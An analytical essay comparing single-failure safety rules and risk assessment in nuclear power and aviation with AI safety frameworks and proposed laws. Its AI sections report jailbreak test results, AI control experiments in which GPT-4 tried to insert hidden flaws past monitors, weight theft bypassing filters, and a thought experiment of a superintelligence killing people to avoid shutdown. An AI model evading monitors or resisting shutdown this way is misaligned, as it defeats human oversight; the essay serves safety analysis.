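Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

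The New York Times reported in 2019 that an early version of MCAS had required a second condition, an unusually high g-force. Boeing removed this condition when it extended MCAS to low speeds, and it increased how far the system could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After the change, a false activation in normal flight required only one wrong signal instead of two.

Whether the system was allowed to rely on one sensor depended on how Boeing classified a false activation. Boeing classified it as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counteract the movement and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition if the failure is rare enough. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, the FAA's guidance would have ruled out relying on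 one sensor.

In fault-tree terms, Boeing treated the accident as a cut set of order two:

accident = (sensor reads too high) · (pilots fail to counteract MCAS)

Suppose the sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the maximum rate allowed for a major failure condition. If one crew in a hundred fails to counteract MCAS, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet that limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 false activations.

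The two events were also dependent. The faulty sensor triggered a stall warning and contributed to misleading speed and altitude readings, which made the pilots' task harder just when safety depended on them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses to a false MCAS activation had not included these additional warnings.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, after mechanics fitted a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also switched off the motor, but they could not move the stabiliser back by hand at high speed. They restored the power, MCAS activated again and all 157 people on board died.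 Pilots could sometimes prevent a crash after the sensor failed, but much less reliably than the classification required.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can also activate only once for each high reading. The FAA's new wording alone would not have prevented the original design, because the ban applies only to conditions classified as catastrophic. An analyst who relies on a safeguard to classify a condition as less severe can avoid the rule that would have required a second safeguard.

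### What the nuclear criterion misses

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the NRC, reviewed the criterion in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005). It said that searching for the worst single failure had exposed design weaknesses and generally produced robust reactors. But operating experience had shown that redundancy alone might not protect against common-cause failures, several independent failures, the loss of support systems or repeated human errors. The NRC had already added separate rules for some of these cases, including a complete loss of alternating-current power and a reactor's failure to shut down automatically.

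The appendix's introduction acknowledges part of this gap by listing "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still need consideration. A defect shared by two pumps could count as a single failure, but only if engineers think to assume it.

The criterion can also direct attention to the wrong accidents. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years and one safety component then fails with a probability of 0.001. The criterion requires engineers to design for this combination, which occurs once in 100 million years. Now suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and a common cause then disables both pumps with a probability of 0.0001. This combination occurs once in 10 million years, which is ten times as often, but the criterion may not cover it.

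NRC staff used computer models of US plants to study what redundancy achieves. The effect of different systems' redundancy on the frequency of core damage varied by two orders of magnitude. Removing redundancy greatly increased the frequency in some cases and hardly changed it in others. The staff considered three alternatives to the criterion, besides continuing to change it case by case:

- Choose which failures to assume according to the frequency of the accident sequences. Engineers could ignore very rare combinations and would have to consider more frequent ones that the criterion leaves out.
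- Reduce the redundancy requirements for systems that matter little to safety.
- Set a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity for frequent events than for rare ones.

The third alternative would sometimes permit a single point of failure. If the limit for an accident is once in a million years and its initiating event occurs once in 10,000 years, a single pump that fails one time in a hundred is enough. For an event that occurs every year, the safety function could fail at most one time in a million. Two identical pumps would be unlikely to achieve that, because a common cause could disable both.

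The staff recommended none of the three, and the committee agreed that choosing one would be premature. The staff paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*, became public in August 2005. The following year the NRC included the work in its early plans for a new set of licensing rules, Part 53.

The Commission has since relaxed the criterion in practice. In 2019 it told its staff to review a small reactor designed by NuScale without assuming that a particular valve in the emergency cooling system would fail to close, and to avoid applying such criteria strictly where safety did not require it. On 25 March 2026 it approved Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the older rules, as K&L Gates reports in *Navigating Nuclear*. Part 53 does not require the single-failure criterion because, according to the NRC's *Part 53*, the criterion does not explicitly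 consider how much a component matters to risk, whereas the new approach combines risk estimates with defence in depth and performance monitoring.

In July 2026 the NRC also proposed letting applicants under the older rules justify departures from Appendix A in their licence applications, without a separate exemption. The NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

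### A rule that needs no failure data

The main argument for keeping the criterion is that engineers can apply it to a new design before anyone knows how often its parts fail. They need to know how the parts are connected and what happens when each one stops working. Estimating the probability of an accident also requires this information, along with failure rates, common-cause parameters and some assurance that the list of accidents is complete.

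Draft guidance for the proposed US rules would reserve the strictest safety analysis for initiating events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. To show with 95% confidence, from operating records alone, that an event is rarer than this, an applicant would need about 30,000 reactor-years without the event. The world's power reactors have together accumulated only about 20,000. Applicants therefore have to estimate the frequency of rare events from models and from data on individual parts.

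The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), supported the proposal overall but questioned the draft guidance's assumption that a reactor that complies with the older rules automatically has adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this assumption for large water-cooled reactors, because experience with them had shaped those rules. It doubted that the assumption holds for new designs with different coolants and little operating history, and suggested a separate assessment for them.

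The criterion works best as a minimum requirement alongside probability estimates. It identifies a vital part that someone has wrongly judged almost certain to work, while probabilistic analysis can find dangerous combinations of two or more failures. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine fixed requirements with probability estimates.

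### AI developers' frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI systems publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to a single-failure rule. For models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, it called for a series of defensive layers, each designed to catch misuse that had passed the earlier ones. It did not require the remaining layers to be sufficient if one failed.

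This difference matters because a system can have several layers and still need every one of them. A developer might use one filter for questions about biological weapons and another for questions about cyberattacks. The developer then relies on more than one layer, but if either filter fails, nothing else covers its subject. The NRC's principle that operators should never rely exclusively on one layer, which Ee and colleagues recommend for AI, becomes a single-failure rule only if it also requires that no single layer be indispensable.

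In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. With filters on the model's inputs and outputs, 4.4% of the prompts succeeded. Without the filters, 86% did, so the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, a separate layer, was far from sufficient alone. These figures describe one older model and should not be applied to current systems.

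OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year required a case that the remaining risk was acceptable. Either company could have shown that its system survives the loss of any one layer of safeguards, but neither framework required it.

The companies also made the final decisions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy made them. An internal group advised OpenAI's leaders, with oversight from a committee of the board, and a corporate governance body reviewed Google DeepMind's safety cases. Outside experts could test the models, but the frameworks gave them no power to stop a release. By contrast, the NRC can refuse a licence, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. Even this power has limits, since Boeing's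 own employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments that AI developers could make, including that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it even if it tried, and that it is trustworthy and would not try.

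A case that relies only on the first argument has a single point of failure. If the tests underestimate what the system can do, the case gives no other reason to rule out a catastrophe. Developers could combine the arguments, but the case would still hold if one failed only if the others were sufficient without it. A control argument that covers only actions below a certain level of ability would fail too if the claim about the system's abilities were wrong.

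Research on AI control is closer to the nuclear method. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested safeguards on the assumption that a powerful model was trying to defeat them. GPT-4 wrote programs and tried to insert hidden flaws, and the safeguards used a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human review to catch them. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test for an AI agent working inside a company.

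These tests assume that alignment has failed and check whether the other layers are enough, so they don't require an estimate of how likely that failure is. But they cover the loss of only that one layer. A full single-failure test would also cover the loss of monitoring, to check whether the model's training and the limits on its access still prevented the harm. If developers cannot show that the model is trustworthy, the access limits would have to be enough on their own.

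### Laws on frontier AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Jackson and colleagues note that both laws, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, leave the methods of assessment largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them.

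Neither law requires these models to stay safe after the loss of any one layer. A separate part of the AI Act, on high-risk uses, comes closer, since under it developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. But this redundancy is optional, and the provision does not define which failures the backup must survive.

The EU and California enforce their rules differently. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission can impose fines. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The attorney general can't enforce a single-failure rule unless the company's framework contains one.

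### A testable rule for AI

Touzet and colleagues argue that the opacity of AI models makes strong guarantees difficult, because developers train the models without a blueprint of how they work internally. A rule about layers could avoid part of this problem. Developers can switch off a filter and measure what gets through without understanding how the model reaches its answers. A workable rule might be:

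*For each listed catastrophic outcome, the system must stay within a stated limit after the loss of any one safety layer and everything that fails with it.*

To apply this rule, developers and regulators would need to settle several points:

- **The outcome and the limit.** "Causes a catastrophe" cannot be tested directly. A test needs a measurable substitute, such as the share of a set of dangerous requests that receive useful answers.
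- **Which systems the rule covers.** The 737 MAX suggests classifying each outcome by how bad it would be without the safeguards. Otherwise a developer could use confidence in a filter to argue that the system needs no second layer.
- **What counts as one layer.** If two monitors use the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could disable both, so testers should also remove them together. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would let the thief run it without any of the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks. Under the nuclear definition, the loss of all these layers would be one failure.
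- **How the layer fails.** A monitor that crashes may block every output, which is safe, whereas one that approves everything is dangerous. The test should use the most harmful plausible failure.
- **What happens during repairs.** If a monitor stops working, the developer could restrict the system until it is restored, or keep enough spare protection to survive another failure in the meantime.
- **Who checks.** Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. The auditors would need to be able to switch off layers themselves, and the regulator would need the power to prevent deployment.

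Testing would be manageable for moderate limits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests succeeds when a particular layer is removed, testers need about 3,000 requests with no successes. Testing each of three layers this way would take about 9,000 requests in total. The results would apply only to requests like those in the test.

Some layers are harder to remove. Testers cannot switch off a model's alignment, so they would have to train or instruct a model to behave badly, as in the control experiments. A model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently.

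Passing the single-failure test would not show that a catastrophe is improbable. If either of two layers is sufficient alone, but a shared cause disables both once every hundred days, the system passes the test and still loses all its protection several times a year. Developers would therefore also need a probability limit, as in aviation.

As with measurements of shared failures, they would have to repeat the tests after each change to the system. Testing MCAS before Boeing removed the g-force condition would not have revealed that the later version relied on one sensor.

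## Cut sets that risk assessments missed before accidents

Removing safety layers one at a time tests only the layers that engineers know about, and a probability limit covers only the accidents in their model. Analysts can miss the cut set behind a real accident by leaving it out of the model, discarding it as too unlikely, or assigning it too low a probability. Boeing, for example, had considered that 737 MAX pilots might fail to counteract MCAS, but underestimated how likely this was. Four earlier accidents, three of them at nuclear plants, involved other oversights.

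### The Browns Ferry fire, 1975

The Reactor Safety Study was the first large PRA of nuclear power. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published a draft in August 1974 and the final version in October 1975. The draft estimated that a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, would occur 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The final estimate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 20,000 reactor-years.

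Between the two versions, on 22 March 1975, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Workers were using a candle flame to look for air leaks around electrical cables, and the flame set fire to a cable tray, according to Beyond Nuclear's *40th Anniversary of Browns Ferry fire signals US reactors still vulnerable* (2015). The tray was in a room directly below the control room of two reactors, and that room held the cables of safety systems together with those of their backups. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of Unit 1 and most of those of Unit 2, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016).

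Operators lowered the pressure in Unit 1 so that a pump from the ordinary water supply could cool it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the water level still fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. After five and a half hours, the operators lost control of all eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. That left one small pump, designed for another purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the fuel was unharmed.

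On paper, losing all cooling required several independent systems to fail, a high-order cut set. The fire alone caused all those failures. Core damage then required only one more event, a failure to find another way to cool the reactor, so the cut set that nearly occurred had order two.

Fault trees based on the plant's drawings could easily have missed this cut set, because the builders had broken the rules for keeping redundant cables apart. The draft study also left it out of its total. In its *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the NRC explains that the team had considered large electrical fires but had not calculated their contribution. The final study added a calculation and concluded that fires made no significant difference.

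That calculation put the chance of a core melt, given the fire, at one in 300. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), whom the NRC had asked to review the study, objected in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that it had treated the failure of the last four relief valves as random, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. In fact, all four valves used compressed air from one tank, and they failed because the operators had used them so often that the air ran out. By the study's reasoning, a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

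The result depends heavily on the figure of one in 300. By 1978, the largest US commercial reactors had operated for about 300 reactor-years. If one such fire happens every 300 reactor-years, and one in 300 of those fires leads to a core melt, fires cause a melt about once in 90,000 reactor-years, which is about a fifth of the study's total melt frequency. If one fire in ten led to a melt, the frequency from fires alone would be nearly seven times the study's total.

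### The Lewis review, 1978

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the review group, whose seven members included both critics and defenders of the study. They found its methods sound but could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its margin of error, because it had too little data, weak statistics and no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures.

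Some errors made the risk look too high. The study gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it adopted many of regulators' cautious assumptions. Other errors made the risk look too low, especially the treatment of common causes and any accident sequences the study may have missed. The group could not weigh these errors against each other.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, so they asked whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the risk. Some members of the group thought that missing sequences would raise the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed no unlisted path to a major accident, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence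 that the risk was so far below the upper limit set by operating experience.

That limit was loose, because 300 reactor-years without a core melt rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the study's figure. Even if the true rate had been twenty times the study's figure, there would have been a 74% chance of no melt in that time.

The group also listed eight kinds of event that could disable several systems at once, including fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, and human error. It believed the main protection against common-cause failures was to prevent or withstand these events, because no one could ever show conclusively whether a model had captured all their effects.

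In light of the review, the NRC (1979) stated in January 1979 that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The Reactor Safety Study had concluded that small leaks, disturbances during normal operation and human error contributed substantially to the risk, but regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's findings.

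But the study had not examined a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that one of the two plants the study examined was Peach Bottom. Its reactors boil water directly to drive the turbines. The other plant was Surry in Virginia, which has Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors. Three Mile Island Unit 2 was also a pressurised-water reactor, but Babcock & Wilcox had designed it. Its steam generators held less water, so a loss of feedwater (the water that carries heat away from the reactor system) raised the reactor's pressure sooner and made its relief valve open more readily.

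The accident began on 28 March 1979, while a maintenance crew was using air and water to clear a blockage. Some of the water probably leaked into the air lines that controlled certain valves. The valves closed and the feedwater pumps stopped. The American Institute of Physics reported that the same fault had occurred at least twice before at the plant.

The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it did not close. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators reduced their flow because an instrument reading led them to think the reactor system was too full. About half the core melted,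 though little radioactive material escaped from the building.

The cut set had four events:

- The feedwater pumps stopped (the initiating event).
- The relief valve stuck open.
- The operators did not recognise the leak and close a second valve that would have stopped it.
- The operators reduced the emergency cooling.

Closed valves also blocked the emergency feedwater for eight minutes. This added to the confusion, but the investigators concluded that it did not significantly affect the outcome, so it is not part of the minimal cut set.

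Both operator errors came from the belief that the reactor had plenty of water, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would have made the accident seem much too unlikely.

The study had therefore identified the right kinds of event, including small leaks and human error, but it had not modelled this combination in this design and did not predict the accident. Nobody had carried out a PRA for Three Mile Island itself.

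Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, but they also thought the study had probably underrated how much operators could help. Operators helped at Browns Ferry and made the accident worse at Three Mile Island, so adding a standard allowance for human behaviour would not have solved the problem.

The accident had nearly happened before, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio, and the operators there also reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the leak after about twenty minutes.

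### How near other incidents came to core damage

An accident precursor is an incident that completes part of a cut set for a serious accident. Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing such incidents with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. In the summer of 1979, the NRC set up a programme to do this, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

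For the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports of incidents at US reactors from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and classified 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they drew one event tree of what had happened and another of what could have followed, and estimated the probability that the incident would have led to severe core damage. The probability was at least one in 1,000 for 52 of the precursors.

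Suppose inspectors discover that a safety system has been out of order for a month. If disturbances that require it happen three times a year, the expected number in that month is 0.25. If the remaining backup fails one time in 100, the probability of core damage is about 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, even though no disturbance happened. Adding up these probabilities for all incidents, with an actual accident counted as 1, and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated frequency of core damage.

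Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or about once every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the core-melt figure in the Reactor Safety Study, although severe core damage is a broader category than core melt. The three main contributors to the estimate were Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that left operators without many of their instruments.

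Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US electricity companies fund, had instead argued that the study's results were probably pessimistic. If they were optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*.

The precursor estimate is very uncertain. Three Mile Island accounts for about half of it, and one accident is too little evidence to tell whether such accidents were happening once every few years or once a century. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two to three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Plants may also have failed to report some incidents, and the analysts had to judge how quickly staff would have repaired the failed equipment.

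Lewis and colleagues had raised a more basic difficulty, which is that precursor analysts have to decide which parts of an incident were luck. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed elsewhere, but the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street are not near misses, because their drivers are steering them. The review group thought that few parts of the Browns Ferry incident were luck.

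But even if half the estimate is removed, the lowest value is 17 times the study's core-melt figure. The individual inputs agreed better, with many of the failure probabilities and initiating-event frequencies within a factor of ten of the study's values. A factor of ten is still a large gap, since two inputs that are each ten times too low make the probability of a cut set of order two a hundred times too low. Even so, the closer agreement suggests that the study described single components more reliably than it described how they failed together.

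Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* reported a lower estimated frequency of core damage for 1980 and 1981 than for 1969–1979, although not all the underlying decreases were statistically significant. US reactors have since operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. Even the lower estimate for 1969–1979 implies about seven over that much operation. Either the changes after Three Mile Island greatly reduced the risk or the original estimate was too high.

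### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the vehicle. NASA at first treated the joint as redundant because either ring could seal it, which implies a cut set of order two.

Tests showed that the joint bent when the rocket ignited, which could move the second O-ring out of position. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. Its rules required redundancy in such a part, but managers waived the requirement a few months later. Gas damaged O-rings on several later flights without causing an accident, and managers took this as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

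The shuttle launched on 28 January 1986 at about 2°C. The coldest previous launch had been at about 12°C, and rubber seals respond more slowly in the cold. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Both rings in one joint failed to seal, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

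NASA kept the cut set on a formal list of critical parts, but managers judged it too improbable to stop the flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving higher figures than management.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights were too few to show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. If the risk was one in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%. But a loss within the first 25 flights was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

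*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on experts' judgement. But the lack of a reliable figure was not a reason to launch. A launch at 2°C was outside NASA's experience, so the earlier flights provided even less evidence about its risk.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant depended on electricity to cool its reactors. If it lost its outside supply, diesel generators would take over, and if those failed, batteries would run essential equipment until workers restored power. Under safety guidelines from 1990, designers did not need to consider a prolonged loss of all alternating current, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired.

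The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. A government panel had said that a great earthquake could strike a nearby part of the offshore trench, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that the resulting wave could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption about the earthquake and asked for further study instead of building new defences.

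Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. The magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site, where many of the generators, batteries and electrical panels were in basements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* notes that the designers had planned for up to eight hours on batteries, but restoring power took nine days.

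In a fault tree that treats failures as independent, this accident would require the loss of outside power, the failure of every generator and the failure to restore power in time. The earthquake and its tsunami caused the first two and made the third very likely. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators then fail one time in 1,000, and repairs take too long one time in ten. Prolonged loss of power would then happen once in 200,000 years. If a tsunami high enough to flood the plant strikes once in 1,000 years, it is 200 times as frequent as that cut set. That tsunami rate is plausible because a great tsunami flooded the coast north of the plant in 869.

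Before the Fukushima accident, analysts had the combination of a large tsunami and a long loss of power available to them, and they discarded it. The guidelines excluded a long loss of power, and TEPCO set aside its own tsunami calculation. A computer program truncates cut sets at a stated threshold, which another analyst can change and test. TEPCO's managers had no comparable threshold for deciding when a disputed earthquake scenario was likely enough to require action.

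One air-cooled generator survived at Unit 6, and workers used it to cool the reactors at Units 5 and 6. Both reactors were saved because this generator differed in design and location from the ones that flooded. More generators of the flooded type might not have saved them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

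P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A risk assessment provides only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The second product covers cases where the argument has a flaw, such as a missing cut set.

Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

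P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe happened, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed. Making the report's estimate ten times smaller would hardly change the total.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. If the theory, model and calculation are sound with probabilities of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999, there is a 1.1% chance that the argument is flawed. In a PRA the model is the most likely weak point, because the Boolean algebra is reliable but analysts can fail to think of an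 event such as the candle.

The formula's main weakness is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 in a billion |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| One in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

In each row, the report's figure is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000. The formula shows that the report cannot support a figure that low without also showing that a flaw would be harmless, though the formula does not give the true risk.

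Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than that it overstates it. Correcting for possible flaws matters much less for larger estimates. For the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the same assumptions about flaws would add only about 2%. Tripling the figure would take roughly a 10% chance of a major omission that raised the rate to one in 1,000.

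*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that this figure was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹². That risk may still be acceptable, but the 10⁻⁴⁰ would contribute virtually nothing to it.

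If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and either would be enough to support the estimate of one in a billion, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the earlier assumptions, the overall probability falls to about two in a billion. But two teams that use the same failure data, drawings and list of initiating events may make the same omission, just as two pumps may share a defect.

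### What the assessments got right

The main defence of PRA is that engineers can use its rankings even when its totals are wrong. If an analyst underestimates the likelihood of every accident sequence by a factor of ten, the order of the sequences stays the same, and so does the best place to spend money. Lewis and colleagues took this view, advising the NRC not to rely on the study's absolute figures but to use the relative importance of different accidents to set priorities for research and inspection.

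The study had already led to one improvement. It found that the largest contributor to core-melt risk at pressurised-water reactors was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. At Surry, these valves kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of weaker pipes. If they failed, the pipes could burst outside the containment building, where the emergency systems could not recover the lost coolant. By 1978, the owners of the affected reactors had addressed the problem.

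Regulators might have improved training and instruments before Three Mile Island if they had acted more readily on the study's findings about small leaks and operators. The ranking was useful in that case, but people neglected it. The accident and the Browns Ferry fire later encouraged the NRC to use quantitative methods more, and fire became a standard part of risk assessments for nuclear plants.

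Thomas Pigford, an engineer on the President's Commission, argued in his *Supplemental View* that Three Mile Island had shown the value of defence in depth, because earlier studies had suggested that such an accident would do far more damage and release more radioactivity. The containment building held, but one success is weak evidence of how containment performs in other accidents. At Fukushima, three reactors lost their cooling for much longer, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

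Like totals, rankings include only the sequences in the model, so a missing sequence has no rank. A reader of the 1974 draft who fixed its most important sequences in order would never have reached the cable fire. Errors can also distort a ranking because they don't always affect every sequence equally. A neglected common cause can make a cut set of order three a thousand times more likely than estimated while leaving a single point of failure unchanged, which would move the larger set from the bottom of the list to the top.

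Precursor studies can correct some of these errors because they start from incidents instead of a list of imagined failures. An analyst who had never thought of a candle or a dropped light bulb can still see in incident reports that several systems sometimes fail together. This works only if partial failures are common enough to occur before the full accident and someone acts on them. There was such a warning at Davis-Besse eighteen months before Three Mile Island, and there were several from damaged O-rings before Challenger.

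## Whether a single event could cause an AI catastrophe

A precursor can leave a system one event away from an accident that would normally take several. The claim that one event could cause an AI catastrophe may therefore mean either that one more event would be enough given the conditions that already hold, or that one event would be enough even if nothing else had gone wrong. Only the second meaning requires a minimal cut set of order one.

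*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) calls a basic event "critical" in a given state of the system if the top event has not occurred but would occur if that basic event did. In the hot-water tank, the gas valve jamming becomes critical once the relief valve has stuck, although every minimal cut set has order two. It stops being critical when the relief valve is repaired. A claim that one further event would cause a catastrophe can therefore be true one month and false the next, while the order of the cut sets stays the same.

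No AI catastrophe has happened, so every minimal cut set still lacks at least one event. The claim that one more event could cause a catastrophe means that some set lacks exactly one. That would not make a catastrophe likely, because the missing event may be improbable.

The event must also be a cause of the catastrophe, not another name for it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Ord's phrase describes the top event, which is the catastrophe itself, and doesn't specify how many things must go wrong first.

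### Deploying one misaligned system

Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) abruptly causes human extinction or permanent decline. Her main example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an ASI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills the people who might switch it off and turns their bodies into paperclips.

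She writes that this hypothesis assumes a single cause, the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. But her account includes further conditions, since the ASI must also be able to reach most of the world's infrastructure, and nothing must counteract its growing influence. If deployment is the one further event, four conditions have to hold:

| Condition | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
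| The system is capable enough to overpower human opposition | No publicly known system is |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | Unknown for future systems; nobody has shown that an alignment technique works at this level of capability |
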